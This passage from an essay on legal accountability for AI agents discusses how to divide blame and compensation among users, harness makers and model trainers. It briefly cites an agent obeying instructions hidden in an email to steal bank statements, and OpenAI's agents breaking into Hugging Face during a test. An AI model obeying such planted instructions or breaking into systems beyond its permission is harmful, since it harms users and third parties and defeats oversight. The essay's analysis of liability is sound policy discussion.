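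Keeping people accountable does require a way to decide which people are responsible. In the bank statement theft described in the section on long tasks, a stranger hid instructions in an email and an agent obeyed them. The stranger committed the theft, but the user gave the agent access to the inbox, one company wrote the harness and another trained the model. The principle that people must stay accountable does not settle how to divide the loss among them. A court would also need records of what the agent read, which tools it called and who had given it permission.

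Corrective agency makes blame harder to assign, because an agent that finds its own way to a goal may do something nobody ordered or expected, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Compensation needs only a rule about who pays, but blame usually requires more, such as showing that somebody intended the harm or should have foreseen it and taken precautions. After several such incidents, a company will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen another.

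People can also remain accountable without approving every action. Branwen's argument about speed suggests that companies will want to remove slow approvals wherever they can. A company that lets an agent make payments without approval can still answer for that decision.

Schneier on Security also suggests that regulators consider whether an AI system may own property or register a business. Lawmakers could decide this without a theory of agency, since a company can already own property and be sued even though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. The details of the law would matter, because if victims could sue only an agent with no money, the people who profited from it would escape responsibility in the way Schneier and Sanders feared.
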